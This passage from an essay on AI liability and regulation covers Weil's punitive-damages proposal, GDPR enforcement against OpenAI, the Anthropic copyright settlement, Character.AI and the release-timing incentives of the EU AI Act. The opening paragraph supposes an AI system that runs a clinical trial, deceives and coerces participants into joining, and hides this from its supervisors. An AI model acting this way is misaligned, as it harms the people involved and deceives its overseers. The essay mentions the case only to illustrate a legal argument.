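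He would therefore make companies pay for the risk of catastrophe when something smaller goes wrong. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. The court finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage on average. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the court adds $20 million of punitive damages to each participant's award.

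The proposal would require large changes to American law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the actual harm. In Weil's example the punitive damages are 200 times the harm. Victims of AI also usually have to prove negligence, which means identifying a reasonable precaution, other than not releasing the system, that would have prevented their injury. Weil would replace negligence with strict liability, which American courts already apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. He would prefer legislatures to make these changes, because companies have to expect liability for it to change their behaviour, and a court can't announce its policy before a case arrives.

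*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) criticizes the plan because punitive damages of this kind might violate the constitutional right to due process, small harms that indicate a large risk may be hard to find, and the awards would give companies only a vague idea of what to fix. It instead favors having the government insure the risk and charge each company according to how dangerous its systems are.

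Estimating a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe is difficult. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and that a jury can do it better because it has seen how the system failed. His reply is strong, but an award of $2 billion gives the right incentive only if a deployment like this is certain to lead to such a case. If the chance were one in ten, the usual formula of harm divided by probability would give $20 billion, which might itself bankrupt the company.

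Weil accepts that his plan fails if small warning incidents are rare, and that companies may work to prevent those incidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. In the discussion under his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he suggests allowing punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. Even then, liability would miss some harms. If one lab published a model that helped a foreign rival, and a third lab then rushed out a dangerous product to stay ahead, no court would hold the first lab responsible. Weil was still presenting the proposal at Harvard College in February 2026.

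### Shavell's four tests

Most countries use both lawsuits and safety regulation. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) proposed four tests for choosing between them.

One factor in choosing between liability and regulation is who knows more about the risk. Companies usually know more about their products than regulators do, so it makes sense to let them choose their own precautions and pay for any harm that results, which favours liability for most AI products. Weil adds that nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so a regulator couldn't write rules that would guarantee safety. But governments probably know more than labs about some threats, such as biological weapons.

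Liability also works only if the company's assets are roughly as large as the harm it might do, whereas a regulator can require a precaution from a company with very little money.

Shavell also asks whether the company would be sued at all. Families who think a chatbot harmed their child know whom to sue, but people who fall ill years after exposure to pollution from many sources may not, and an author may never learn that a lab copied her book. Regulation has the advantage if discovering the harm takes a government investigation.

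The remaining test is administrative cost. By some estimates, lawsuits use up a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. But they happen only after harm, while a regulator has to check companies that would never have harmed anyone. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) treats this saving as an important reason to prefer negligence law. The saving matters less for frontier AI, because a regulator would have only a handful of labs to inspect.

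Shavell concluded that governments should regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly and leave ordinary accidents mainly to the courts. The same tests support advance rules for AI where the harm could exceed a company's assets or where victims couldn't trace it, and liability for most other harms. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell shows that combining regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone, because regulators make mistakes when they know too little and some companies escape suit or can't pay.

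Weil's own plan is partly an advance rule. He would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities grow, and a developer that couldn't afford the insurance or show that it had enough capital couldn't release its product. Supporters of regulation want a public agency to decide whether a product can be released, while Weil would leave that decision largely to insurers and investors, who would lose money if they misjudged the risk.

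## Do penalties arrive in time, and are they large enough?

An insurer will charge a careless lab more only if it expects a court or regulator to make the lab pay. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in Europe suggests that payment isn't certain. Italy acted within four months, but more than three years later OpenAI had paid no fine for the launch.

### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company had no office in the European Union, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers foreign companies that offer services to people there. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and it has to tell people how it uses the data. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's models on text collected across the web, much of it about people who had never used the service.

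On 20 March 2023 a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading about the fault in the press. On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, objecting that the company had not told people it was using their data, had no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked Italian users.

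On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists them with OpenAI's responses. By 28 April OpenAI had published a notice about training, given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data or asking for its deletion, let users keep their chats out of training, and added an age check that relied on users stating their own age. ChatGPT returned to Italy that day.

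OpenAI did not meet every condition. It was still researching how to correct false statements about people. The Garante had also ordered an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content to be agreed with the regulator in advance. OpenAI bought newspaper advertisements and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer without consulting the Garante, which rejected the campaign as inadequate.

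The investigation went on for another 18 months. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Of this, €9 million was for failings in its legal basis, its information to the public and its age checks, and €320,000 was for not reporting the data breach to the Garante. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for the failed campaign.

The Garante found that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal basis for training on web data before it started using the data, but it did not rule that such training was unlawful. The company's first draft assessment of the privacy risks was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch.

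OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation that had not planned a major consumer service, and that it had quickly improved its practices when ChatGPT became popular. The Garante replied that the law applies before a company starts using people's data, whether or not the product succeeds. It treated OpenAI's decision to attend to the GDPR only after ChatGPT succeeded as evidence of serious negligence. That seems right for the simpler duties, such as providing a privacy notice, which was clearly compulsory without a new ruling on AI.

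OpenAI's fine was 1.58 per cent of its 2023 revenue, or less than six days' income, and the company could have settled the matter by paying half. The GDPR's upper limit for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4 per cent of the previous year's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, which for OpenAI was about €38 million. Because that limit rises with revenue, which reportedly reached about $13 billion in 2025, a decision in 2026 could have cost OpenAI more than $500 million for a single violation. The rising limit partly corrects for delay, but only if the authority uses it and the decision survives in court.

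### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision in court, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a financial guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI had raised ten objections, and the court examined only the first, that the Garante had no power to decide the case.

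The objection rests on the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. When a company uses personal data across several EU countries, the authority where it has its main or only EU establishment takes the lead and works with the others. A company with no EU establishment gets no lead authority, so each national authority can act for its own territory. The Garante could therefore act on its own when it banned ChatGPT in 2023 and when it opened formal proceedings in January 2024. But on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment.

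The GDPR doesn't specify what happens to a pending case when a company gains an EU establishment. The court relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. According to that opinion, the company can then use the one-stop-shop, and the case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. The Garante made its final decision almost nine months after the Irish recognition, so in the court's view the Garante should already have sent the file to Dublin.

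The Garante had sent Ireland the part of the file on continuing violations and kept the part on violations that had ended before February 2024. The opinion described its subject as "mainly" continuing violations, and the Garante read this as excluding finished ones. The court thought "mainly" meant only that the problem usually arises with continuing violations, since a company's circumstances are more likely to change during a long one. The court also objected that the Garante's approach would force a judge to analyse the violations before knowing who was allowed to investigate them.

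The Garante also argued that the rules in force at the time of each violation should determine who could punish it. The court answered that the rules had stayed the same and already covered the change in OpenAI's circumstances. An event in 2024 therefore removed the Garante's power over conduct in 2022, a kind of backdating that involved no retroactive law.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, reject this reasoning, mainly because the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could judge it. An authority leads a case because the company has an establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none anywhere in the EU when it launched ChatGPT. If Ireland has no power over that period and every other authority lost its power in February 2024, no authority can punish conduct at the launch. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle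 the question.

*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (ADVANT Nctm, 2026) takes a calmer view, presuming that the Irish authority will deal with the alleged violations and that the file "merely changes hands". The Board's opinion supports this by describing the case as continuing before the new lead authority. But the opinion is not binding law, and the court did not have to decide what Ireland could do with the file. The risk of a gap in enforcement is probably greatest for a single completed act, such as the failure to report the March 2023 breach. Ireland can more easily examine practices that OpenAI continued after its recognition there.

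In June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). There is no sign that it did. In late November, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) still ended with the annulment, although a tracker can miss a filing.

If other courts follow the ruling, it will reward companies that launch in the EU before opening an office there. A lab that opens a Dublin office before launching answers to the Irish authority from the first day, while one that opens the office later may escape judgment on its early conduct. Christakis and Monga apply this to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately. If DeepSeek won recognition for a European office a month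 before one of those authorities fined it, the court's reasoning would void that fine and stop the other cases.

OpenAI may not have planned this outcome. It incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian ban, and large American technology companies commonly choose Dublin. A company that deliberately copied this sequence would take a risk, because any national authority could ban its product until its office gained recognition.

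### What regulators achieved without a lasting fine

Bans and negotiations changed AI companies' conduct more than fines did. OpenAI made most of the changes Italy wanted within a month of the ban, and kept them after the fine was overturned. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with changing a product that hundreds of millions of people used, and argues that OpenAI would not have made the changes voluntarily.

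The threat to a company's market explains most of the difference. A fine two years later cost OpenAI a few days' revenue at most, whereas the ban immediately closed a market with 1.8 million monthly users and could have spread to other countries. Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened their own investigations. The changes were also easy to make. OpenAI could write a notice and add a form in a few weeks, but it couldn't have retrained its models without the data of everyone in Italy.

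The Irish authority used the same kind of pressure on X in August 2024. X had begun using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot. The authority, which had already persuaded Meta to pause similar training, asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order. X agreed to permanently stop using the posts, and the case ended in September, about four months after the training began. X paid nothing, and no court ruled on whether the training was lawful. The authority opened a fuller inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

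Italy moved even faster against DeepSeek. In January 2025, days after the company released the model that made it famous, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had claimed it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. Christakis, writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum in March 2026, described the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market. Italy therefore gained the most control over a company that refused to engage at all, but it did not get a safer product.

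Britain, which is outside the one-stop-shop, negotiated with DeepSeek instead. On 8 October 2026 the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), named ten developers that had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. They were DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Cohere and Stability AI. The companies agreed to explain more clearly how they use people's data, make it easier for people to exercise their rights, and assess their own safeguards more strictly. This took two years of scrutiny (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO had also chosen an eleventh company, xAI, but paused that work after opening a formal investigation into Grok, which is still under way.

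The result is hard to judge from outside, because the announcement mixes changes that companies have made with ones they have only promised, and the ICO has an interest in presenting its negotiations as effective. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) adds that the regulator is monitoring the companies' progress. In January, the ICO's *Millions of UK AI users* (2026) had claimed similar successes, crediting the regulator's work with changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta.

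The ICO also acknowledged that current training methods make it hard for developers to comply with UK data protection law, and it is raising the problem with the government. A developer could reasonably take this as a sign that the law may change to fit what developers already do, as taxi law did with Uber. The ICO could also just be admitting that Parliament never considered such models. Either way, the developers that collected data before negotiating have kept the models they built with it.

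These interventions also left the main legal question open. Promises made by X and OpenAI bind only those companies, and a new lab learns little from them about whether it may train on public posts. The European Data Protection Board's December 2024 opinion on AI models has helped somewhat, but a regulator that settles every case can't show the next developer where the legal limit lies. After the Italian fine, a representative of another national authority said that its own decision on OpenAI was ready, but by March 2026 neither that decision nor any other final decision about the launch had appeared.

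The Court of Rome left intact the most effective tool, a national authority's power under the GDPR to take provisional measures when people's rights urgently need protection, even if another country has the lead. An authority that wants to act against a new product therefore has reason to impose an emergency ban before it has investigated thoroughly. This speeds up enforcement but makes it more likely that the authority will stop something harmless.

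### Large fines and small receipts

Amazon's case shows that fines can fail even when the regulator is in the right country. A French campaign group complained in May 2018 about the company's targeted advertising. In 2021 Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million, about 0.2 per cent of its 2020 revenue, for targeting advertising without proper consent. Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled the fine in March 2026, almost eight years after the complaint and within days of the Rome judgment. The court largely accepted that Amazon had broken the law, but it found that the regulator had not properly assessed whether Amazon was at fault or whether the fine was proportionate, and invited the regulator to reassess the case.

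PPC Land, citing the consultancy Alliance Risk, reports that GDPR fines since May 2018 total €7.1 billion, of which about €2.8 billion has been annulled in court or is being contested. The privacy campaign group noyb claimed in September 2025 that companies had paid only 0.6 per cent of the fines Ireland had announced against large American technology firms. Companies usually don't pay while they appeal and can use the money in the meantime, so this figure reflects delay as well as leniency. It could rise sharply if Ireland wins its biggest cases.

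Clearview AI, the facial recognition company whose American settlement came up earlier, has resisted European regulators. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million because Clearview had ignored its order. The company has no European office and argues that European law doesn't apply to it, and it is not known to have paid any of these fines. The four main fines add up to several times its yearly revenue, which was reportedly about $16 million in 2024, but no fine deters a company if the authority can't reach its money.

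The Dutch authority responded by looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. Because Clearview was short of cash, American claimants settled for a 23 per cent stake in the company, then worth about $50 million. They will be paid only if the company does well, which gives people who object to the business a reason to want it to grow. An earlier American settlement did more to change the product. In 2022 Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States, though it continued to serve the police.

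### Anthropic's $1.5 billion

The largest payment by an AI developer in this group came from a private lawsuit. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites to build a library for training and research. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned them. Three authors sued in August 2024 (*Bartz v. Anthropic*).

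In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, as was scanning books the company had bought, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. In July he let the authors sue on behalf of everyone whose books were in the two largest pirate collections, which greatly increased the potential damages. US law allows at least $750 in damages for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The final list had about 482,000 works, so the possible award ran from about $360 million to more than $70 billion.

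Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to delete any model, and the settlement covered only its past conduct. The judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025.

Whether this was a large penalty depends on what Anthropic gained. If it saved only the price of the books, the penalty was large, because seven million books at $20 each would have cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. Buying them would also have been lawful. But buying and scanning takes time, and the company was trying to catch up with OpenAI. The settlement was about 30 per cent of its annual revenue, which was running at more than $5 billion, but less than 1 per cent of the $183 billion at which investors had just valued it. At the 10 per cent discount rate used earlier, the settlement was worth only about $1 billion in mid-2021,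 when Anthropic downloaded the largest collection. If piracy contributed even 1 per cent of the company's later value, the company gained more than it paid.

Still, a lab in the same position today should not necessarily make the same choice. Nobody at Anthropic could have known in 2021 that the company would be able to pay $1.5 billion four years later. A smaller developer with the same library might have gone bankrupt. The ruling also identified a lawful way for labs to get books. In this case, after-the-fact judgment did provide some of the information its defenders promise, although it took four years.

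Other rulings on training have been mixed. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same district, also ruled for the developer in a case against Meta. But he thought the plaintiffs had argued their case badly, and that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances because it floods the market with competing works. In November 2025 a London court largely rejected Getty Images' claims against Stability AI, holding that an image model was not itself an infringing copy. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had unlawfully memorised song lyrics. Both sides could find support for their forecasts in these rulings.

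A small defendant may go out of business before the court rules. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a legal search start-up, in May 2020 for training its system on material from the Westlaw service. Ross closed in January 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, and the court did not reject its main fair use defence until February 2025. The legal fees therefore penalised Ross before the court had decided whether its defence was valid.

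### Orders to delete models

A regulator can also take away what a company built. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, often can't fine a company for a first offence, so it began requiring companies to delete algorithms trained on data they should not have used.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, which it sold to businesses. The FTC alleged that it had misled customers about when it used the technology and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed from users' pictures, but it paid no fine. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete models built on data that a diet app had collected from children without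 their parents' consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar order in 2023 and a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

Ordering a company to delete a model avoids two weaknesses of fines. The company loses more when the model is more valuable, without the regulator having to estimate the company's gain, and the order works even against a company with no money. But deletion is less effective when it comes late. The free version of ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had replaced there before Italy issued its fine. An order to delete GPT-3.5 in November 2024 would have cost OpenAI little unless it also covered newer models developed from the same data. A regulator would hesitate to issue an order that broad because it could shut down a service that millions of people use, which is the same reason cities hesitated to ban Uber.

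Such orders also depend on politics. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of providing a feature that could produce unlimited false customer reviews from very little input. That December it finalised an order banning Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or testimonials. Two of the five commissioners had dissented, partly because the FTC had not shown that the reviews had deceived anyone. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chair in January 2025. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint had been legally inadequate and that the order burdened AI innovation.

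The reversal may have been right, since people could also use the feature to write honest reviews, and the FTC had usually acted against people who post false reviews, not against the makers of writing tools. But as with the crypto cases, the outcome depended on who was in office, so a developer can't tell from the reversal how a later commission will see the same product.

### Character.AI

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users talk to invented characters, and many of the users were teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of the characters. His mother sued the company, Google and both founders that October, and other families later sued too.

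By then the founders had left. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehired Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their researchers. Much of the money went to buying out the company's shareholders, and Shazeer alone reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars.

In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle several families' cases. In July the Garante fined the company €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The Garante found shortcomings in its information to users, its safeguards for children and its age checks. The company had also been late to assess its privacy risks and appoint an EU representative. The fine was probably less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, which its chief executive had put at about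 $30 million in 2025.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits probably contributed, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the company's other troubles. It had lost its founders and then cut off some of its keenest users, and it was competing with much richer companies that offered free chatbots. The Italian fine was far too small to matter.

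In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Google had paid roughly 84 times as much two years earlier. Character.AI said the service will keep running, but under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer to the buyer. Anyone who wins a claim against the bankrupt company must share what remains with its other creditors, and the money from the Google deal went to the shareholders long ago.

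This is the judgment-proof problem in an ordinary company, without a catastrophe. It also shows why the families sued Google and the founders. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the claims in the Setzer case, including those against Google. A founder who expects to be liable after selling has much more reason to make the product safe before the sale.

### Speed against size

The table compares the main cases. The lag runs from the start of the practice, except where it says otherwise.

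| Case | Lag | Sum | Share of yearly revenue | Did the practice stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban on ChatGPT | 4 months | None | None | Service closed for about four weeks, then returned with changes |
| Italy's fine on OpenAI | 23 months to the fine, 39 to its annulment | €15 million, annulled | 1.6% | Training continued |
| X's promise on Grok | 4 months | None | None | Yes, for the posts concerned |
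| Italy's ban on DeepSeek | Under a month | None | None | Largely, in Italy |
| UK talks with ten developers | About 2 years of scrutiny | None | None | Some practices changed, some changes only promised |
| Amazon | 38 months from complaint to fine, almost 8 years to annulment | €746 million, annulled | 0.2% | Regulator to reassess |
| Clearview AI (four EU fines) | About 5 to 7 years | €90.5 million, none known to be paid | About 600% | No |
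| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | About 4 years | $1.5 billion | About 30% | Pirated copies to be destroyed, training continued |
| Everalbum | About 4 years | None | None | Yes, models to be deleted |
| Rytr | Over 3 years | None | None | Ordered to stop, but order withdrawn after a year |
| Italy's fine on Character.AI | Almost 4 years | €158,000 | Under 1% | Not because of the fine |

Among the cases in the table, only the interventions that came years late cost companies money. The table covers famous cases, so it can't show the average result of enforcement, and it leaves out companies that behaved well because they feared a penalty. But it is enough to test whether the GDPR's fines could deter an early launch. Suppose a lab would face the highest possible fine, 4 per cent of a year's revenue, two years after launch. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, that fine is worth 3.3 per cent at launch.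 If the lab puts the chance of paying at 0.3, the expected penalty is about 1 per cent of a year's revenue. Any lab that expects to gain more than that by launching early would go ahead.

Rapid growth would raise the gain as well as the fine. European authorities reached only one final decision on ChatGPT's launch, and it was annulled, which suggests that 0.3 is a high estimate. A ban in the first months is a stronger deterrent because it takes away the early users the lab was hurrying to get.

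## Do start dates and exemptions reward early release?

A developer can have a reason to hurry even when it expects regulators to act promptly. If a law takes effect on a fixed date and exempts products already on the market, a company that releases just before that date avoids the cost of complying. The more it saves, the less finished a product it will be willing to ship to qualify for the exemption.

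How much a company saves by releasing early depends on which rules an existing product escapes, for how long, and which later changes end the exemption. If any update ended the exemption, software companies would gain little, because they update their products constantly. But if only a complete rebuild ends it, a company can release early and keep improving the product under the old law.

### The EU AI Act

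The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies in stages. One set of duties covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Another covers high-risk systems, meaning AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, or sold for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed part of the timetable.

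The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models also have to assess serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers of models that were on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this deadline did not change.

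In practice the advantage was smaller than two years. The European Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission also promised leniency in the first year to developers that had signed its code of practice but not yet carried out every commitment. A lab that released in August 2025 instead of July therefore took on a year of duties with no immediate risk of a fine, so the July release had an advantage mainly in the second year.

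The guidelines on what counts as a new model are more generous. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns general abilities from a very large amount of data. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) reads the Commission's guidelines as treating everything the original developer does after a large pre-training run as work on the same model. On that reading, the developer would lose the extra time only by doing another large pre-training run. Under the Commission's earlier working documents, a model would have counted as new if its developer used more than a third of the original training compute to modify it. The guidelines keep the one-third test only for companies that modify another company's model.

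Developers now give models many of their abilities after pre-training, so under this reading a lab could have released an early version in July 2025, trained it much further over two years and had no obligations under these rules until August 2027. That would be risky, because the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice. Even after the deadline, older models won't have to meet every requirement. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that developers need not retrain a model or make it unlearn data where doing so isn't feasible, but they must disclose and justify missing information.

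Article 111 of the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For most systems the exemption has no end date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers customers, so an employer that buys an exempt hiring tool is free of its own duties under those rules. According to the preamble of the amending regulation, after one lawful sale before the cut-off, a company can keep selling the same type and model without new certification as long as the design stays the same.

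The preamble to the original Act treats a significant change as essentially the same as a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the company did not plan for in its first official assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An exempt system may never have had such an assessment, so a company that wants to replace the model inside its hiring tool may struggle to tell whether it will lose the exemption.

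The 2026 amendments also moved the cut-off from 2 August 2026 for every high-risk system to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies gained 16 months in the first case and two years in the second to release systems that may never have to comply. The EU's stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That justifies postponing the duties, but not permanently exempting systems released during the delay.

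The EU gave existing products much less time where it saw a more urgent problem. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to put machine-readable marks on the output of new systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Older systems had only until 2 December, two months less than the Commission had proposed, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The extra time covered only marking, and companies need not mark content generated before August (William Fry, *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, 2026). On 2 December the EU also banned systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, including systems that lack adequate safeguards against producing such material. The ban has no exemption for older systems.

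### Product liability and American state laws

The EU's new Product Liability Directive starts to apply on 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. It also expressly treats software as a product, which the 1985 directive had left in doubt. Companies that sell AI agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

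The directive covers products released after 8 December. Its original text read "after 9 December", which would have left products released that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

A model released on 8 December stays under the old rules indefinitely, unless its maker changes it substantially. The directive's preamble treats a product as newly released when a software update or continuous learning substantially modifies it. Replacing the model inside a chatbot could well count, while fixing a bug normally would not. For products the directive does cover, Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, warns small software firms that a missing security update can make them liable while they still control the product. He also notes that five days before the start date, the Austrian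 government had not yet sent parliament its bill to implement the directive.

American state laws give developers less reason to release early because most of their duties apply to the company rather than to individual models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, including those involving older models. Only its requirement to publish a report on each model depends on the release date. A developer must publish that report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and its framework must explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

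New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. Because the audits cover a company's practices, it can't avoid them by releasing a model in December.

| Law | Start date | What an earlier product escapes | For how long | What ends the exemption early |
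|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | The duties on the model | Until 2 August 2027 | A new large pre-training run |
| AI Act: listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | The high-risk duties | No limit, except for public authorities | A significant design change |
| AI Act: AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | The high-risk duties | No limit, except for public authorities | A significant design change |
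| AI Act: marking output | 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marks | Until 2 December 2026 | Release of a new system |
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Liability without fault that clearly covers software | No limit | A substantial modification |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The report on the model | No limit | A substantial modification |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The report on the model | No limit | A substantial modification |
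| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Not the audits | – | – |

### A week before and a week after

Suppose a company has built a model that ranks job applicants. Complying with the high-risk rules would cost €400,000 at release and €100,000 a year afterwards. The company expects to sell the tool for five years and can earn 10 per cent a year on its money.

If the company releases the tool on 9 December 2027, a week after the cut-off, it pays about €780,000 in compliance costs, in present value. It can avoid those costs by releasing on 25 November, but it had planned to spend those two weeks testing whether the model treats women fairly. Skipping the tests would therefore save it about €780,000 and add two weeks of sales. Discrimination law still applies, so the company might hesitate if it expected lawsuits to cost more than it would gain.

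The exemption also gives the company a reason not to improve the tool. Two years later a fairer model becomes available, but installing it would count as a significant change. The company would owe €400,000 at once and €100,000 a year for the remaining three years. It will keep the old model unless the new one adds more than these costs to its profit.

A time limit on the exemption would weaken both incentives. If every exempt tool had to comply after two years, releasing in November would be worth only about €240,000. The company would also have no reason to keep the old model after that, because it would have to pay for compliance either way.

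### Have developers timed their releases?

No AI developer is known to have brought a release forward to beat a legal deadline. The best-known releases around the deadline for general-purpose models came shortly after it. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began, although releasing it a week earlier could have given the company until 2027 to comply. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. If that model used the same pre-training run as Claude Opus 4, on sale since May, the guidelines would arguably let it keep the earlier release date anyway.

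Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released major models in the last weeks of 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. But they already published safety reports on their main models, so they had little to gain from releasing early, and competition among them better explains the timing. Legal uncertainty has also kept products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld models that handle both images and text from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

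These cases don't show that exemptions are harmless. The cut-off for the most valuable exemption, which covers high-risk systems, is still a year away. That exemption matters most to makers of hiring and credit software, whose release dates attract far less attention than those of new chatbots.

Companies in other industries do respond to start dates. Katherine Rittenhouse and Matthew Zaragoza-Watkins found in 2018 that American buyers had brought forward purchases of heavy lorries before a stricter emissions standard took effect in 2007, so sales rose in the months before that date and fell in the months after. Hauliers could buy existing lorries early, but a lab can't release a model it hasn't finished training, so any rush is probably limited to products that are nearly ready.

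### Old power plants

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 produced the best-studied exemption of this kind. New power plants had to meet national emission standards, but existing plants were exempt unless their owners modified them in ways that increased pollution. In 1977 Congress added a permit process for new plants and major modifications. Legislators expected the old plants to wear out and close.

Many of the exempt plants stayed open. Congress's auditors reported in 2012 that generating units from 1978 or earlier produced 45 per cent of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010, but 75 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. These figures don't prove that the exemption kept the plants open, since a plant that is already paid for is cheap to run. Other rules, including a national limit on sulphur dioxide, also covered many old plants.

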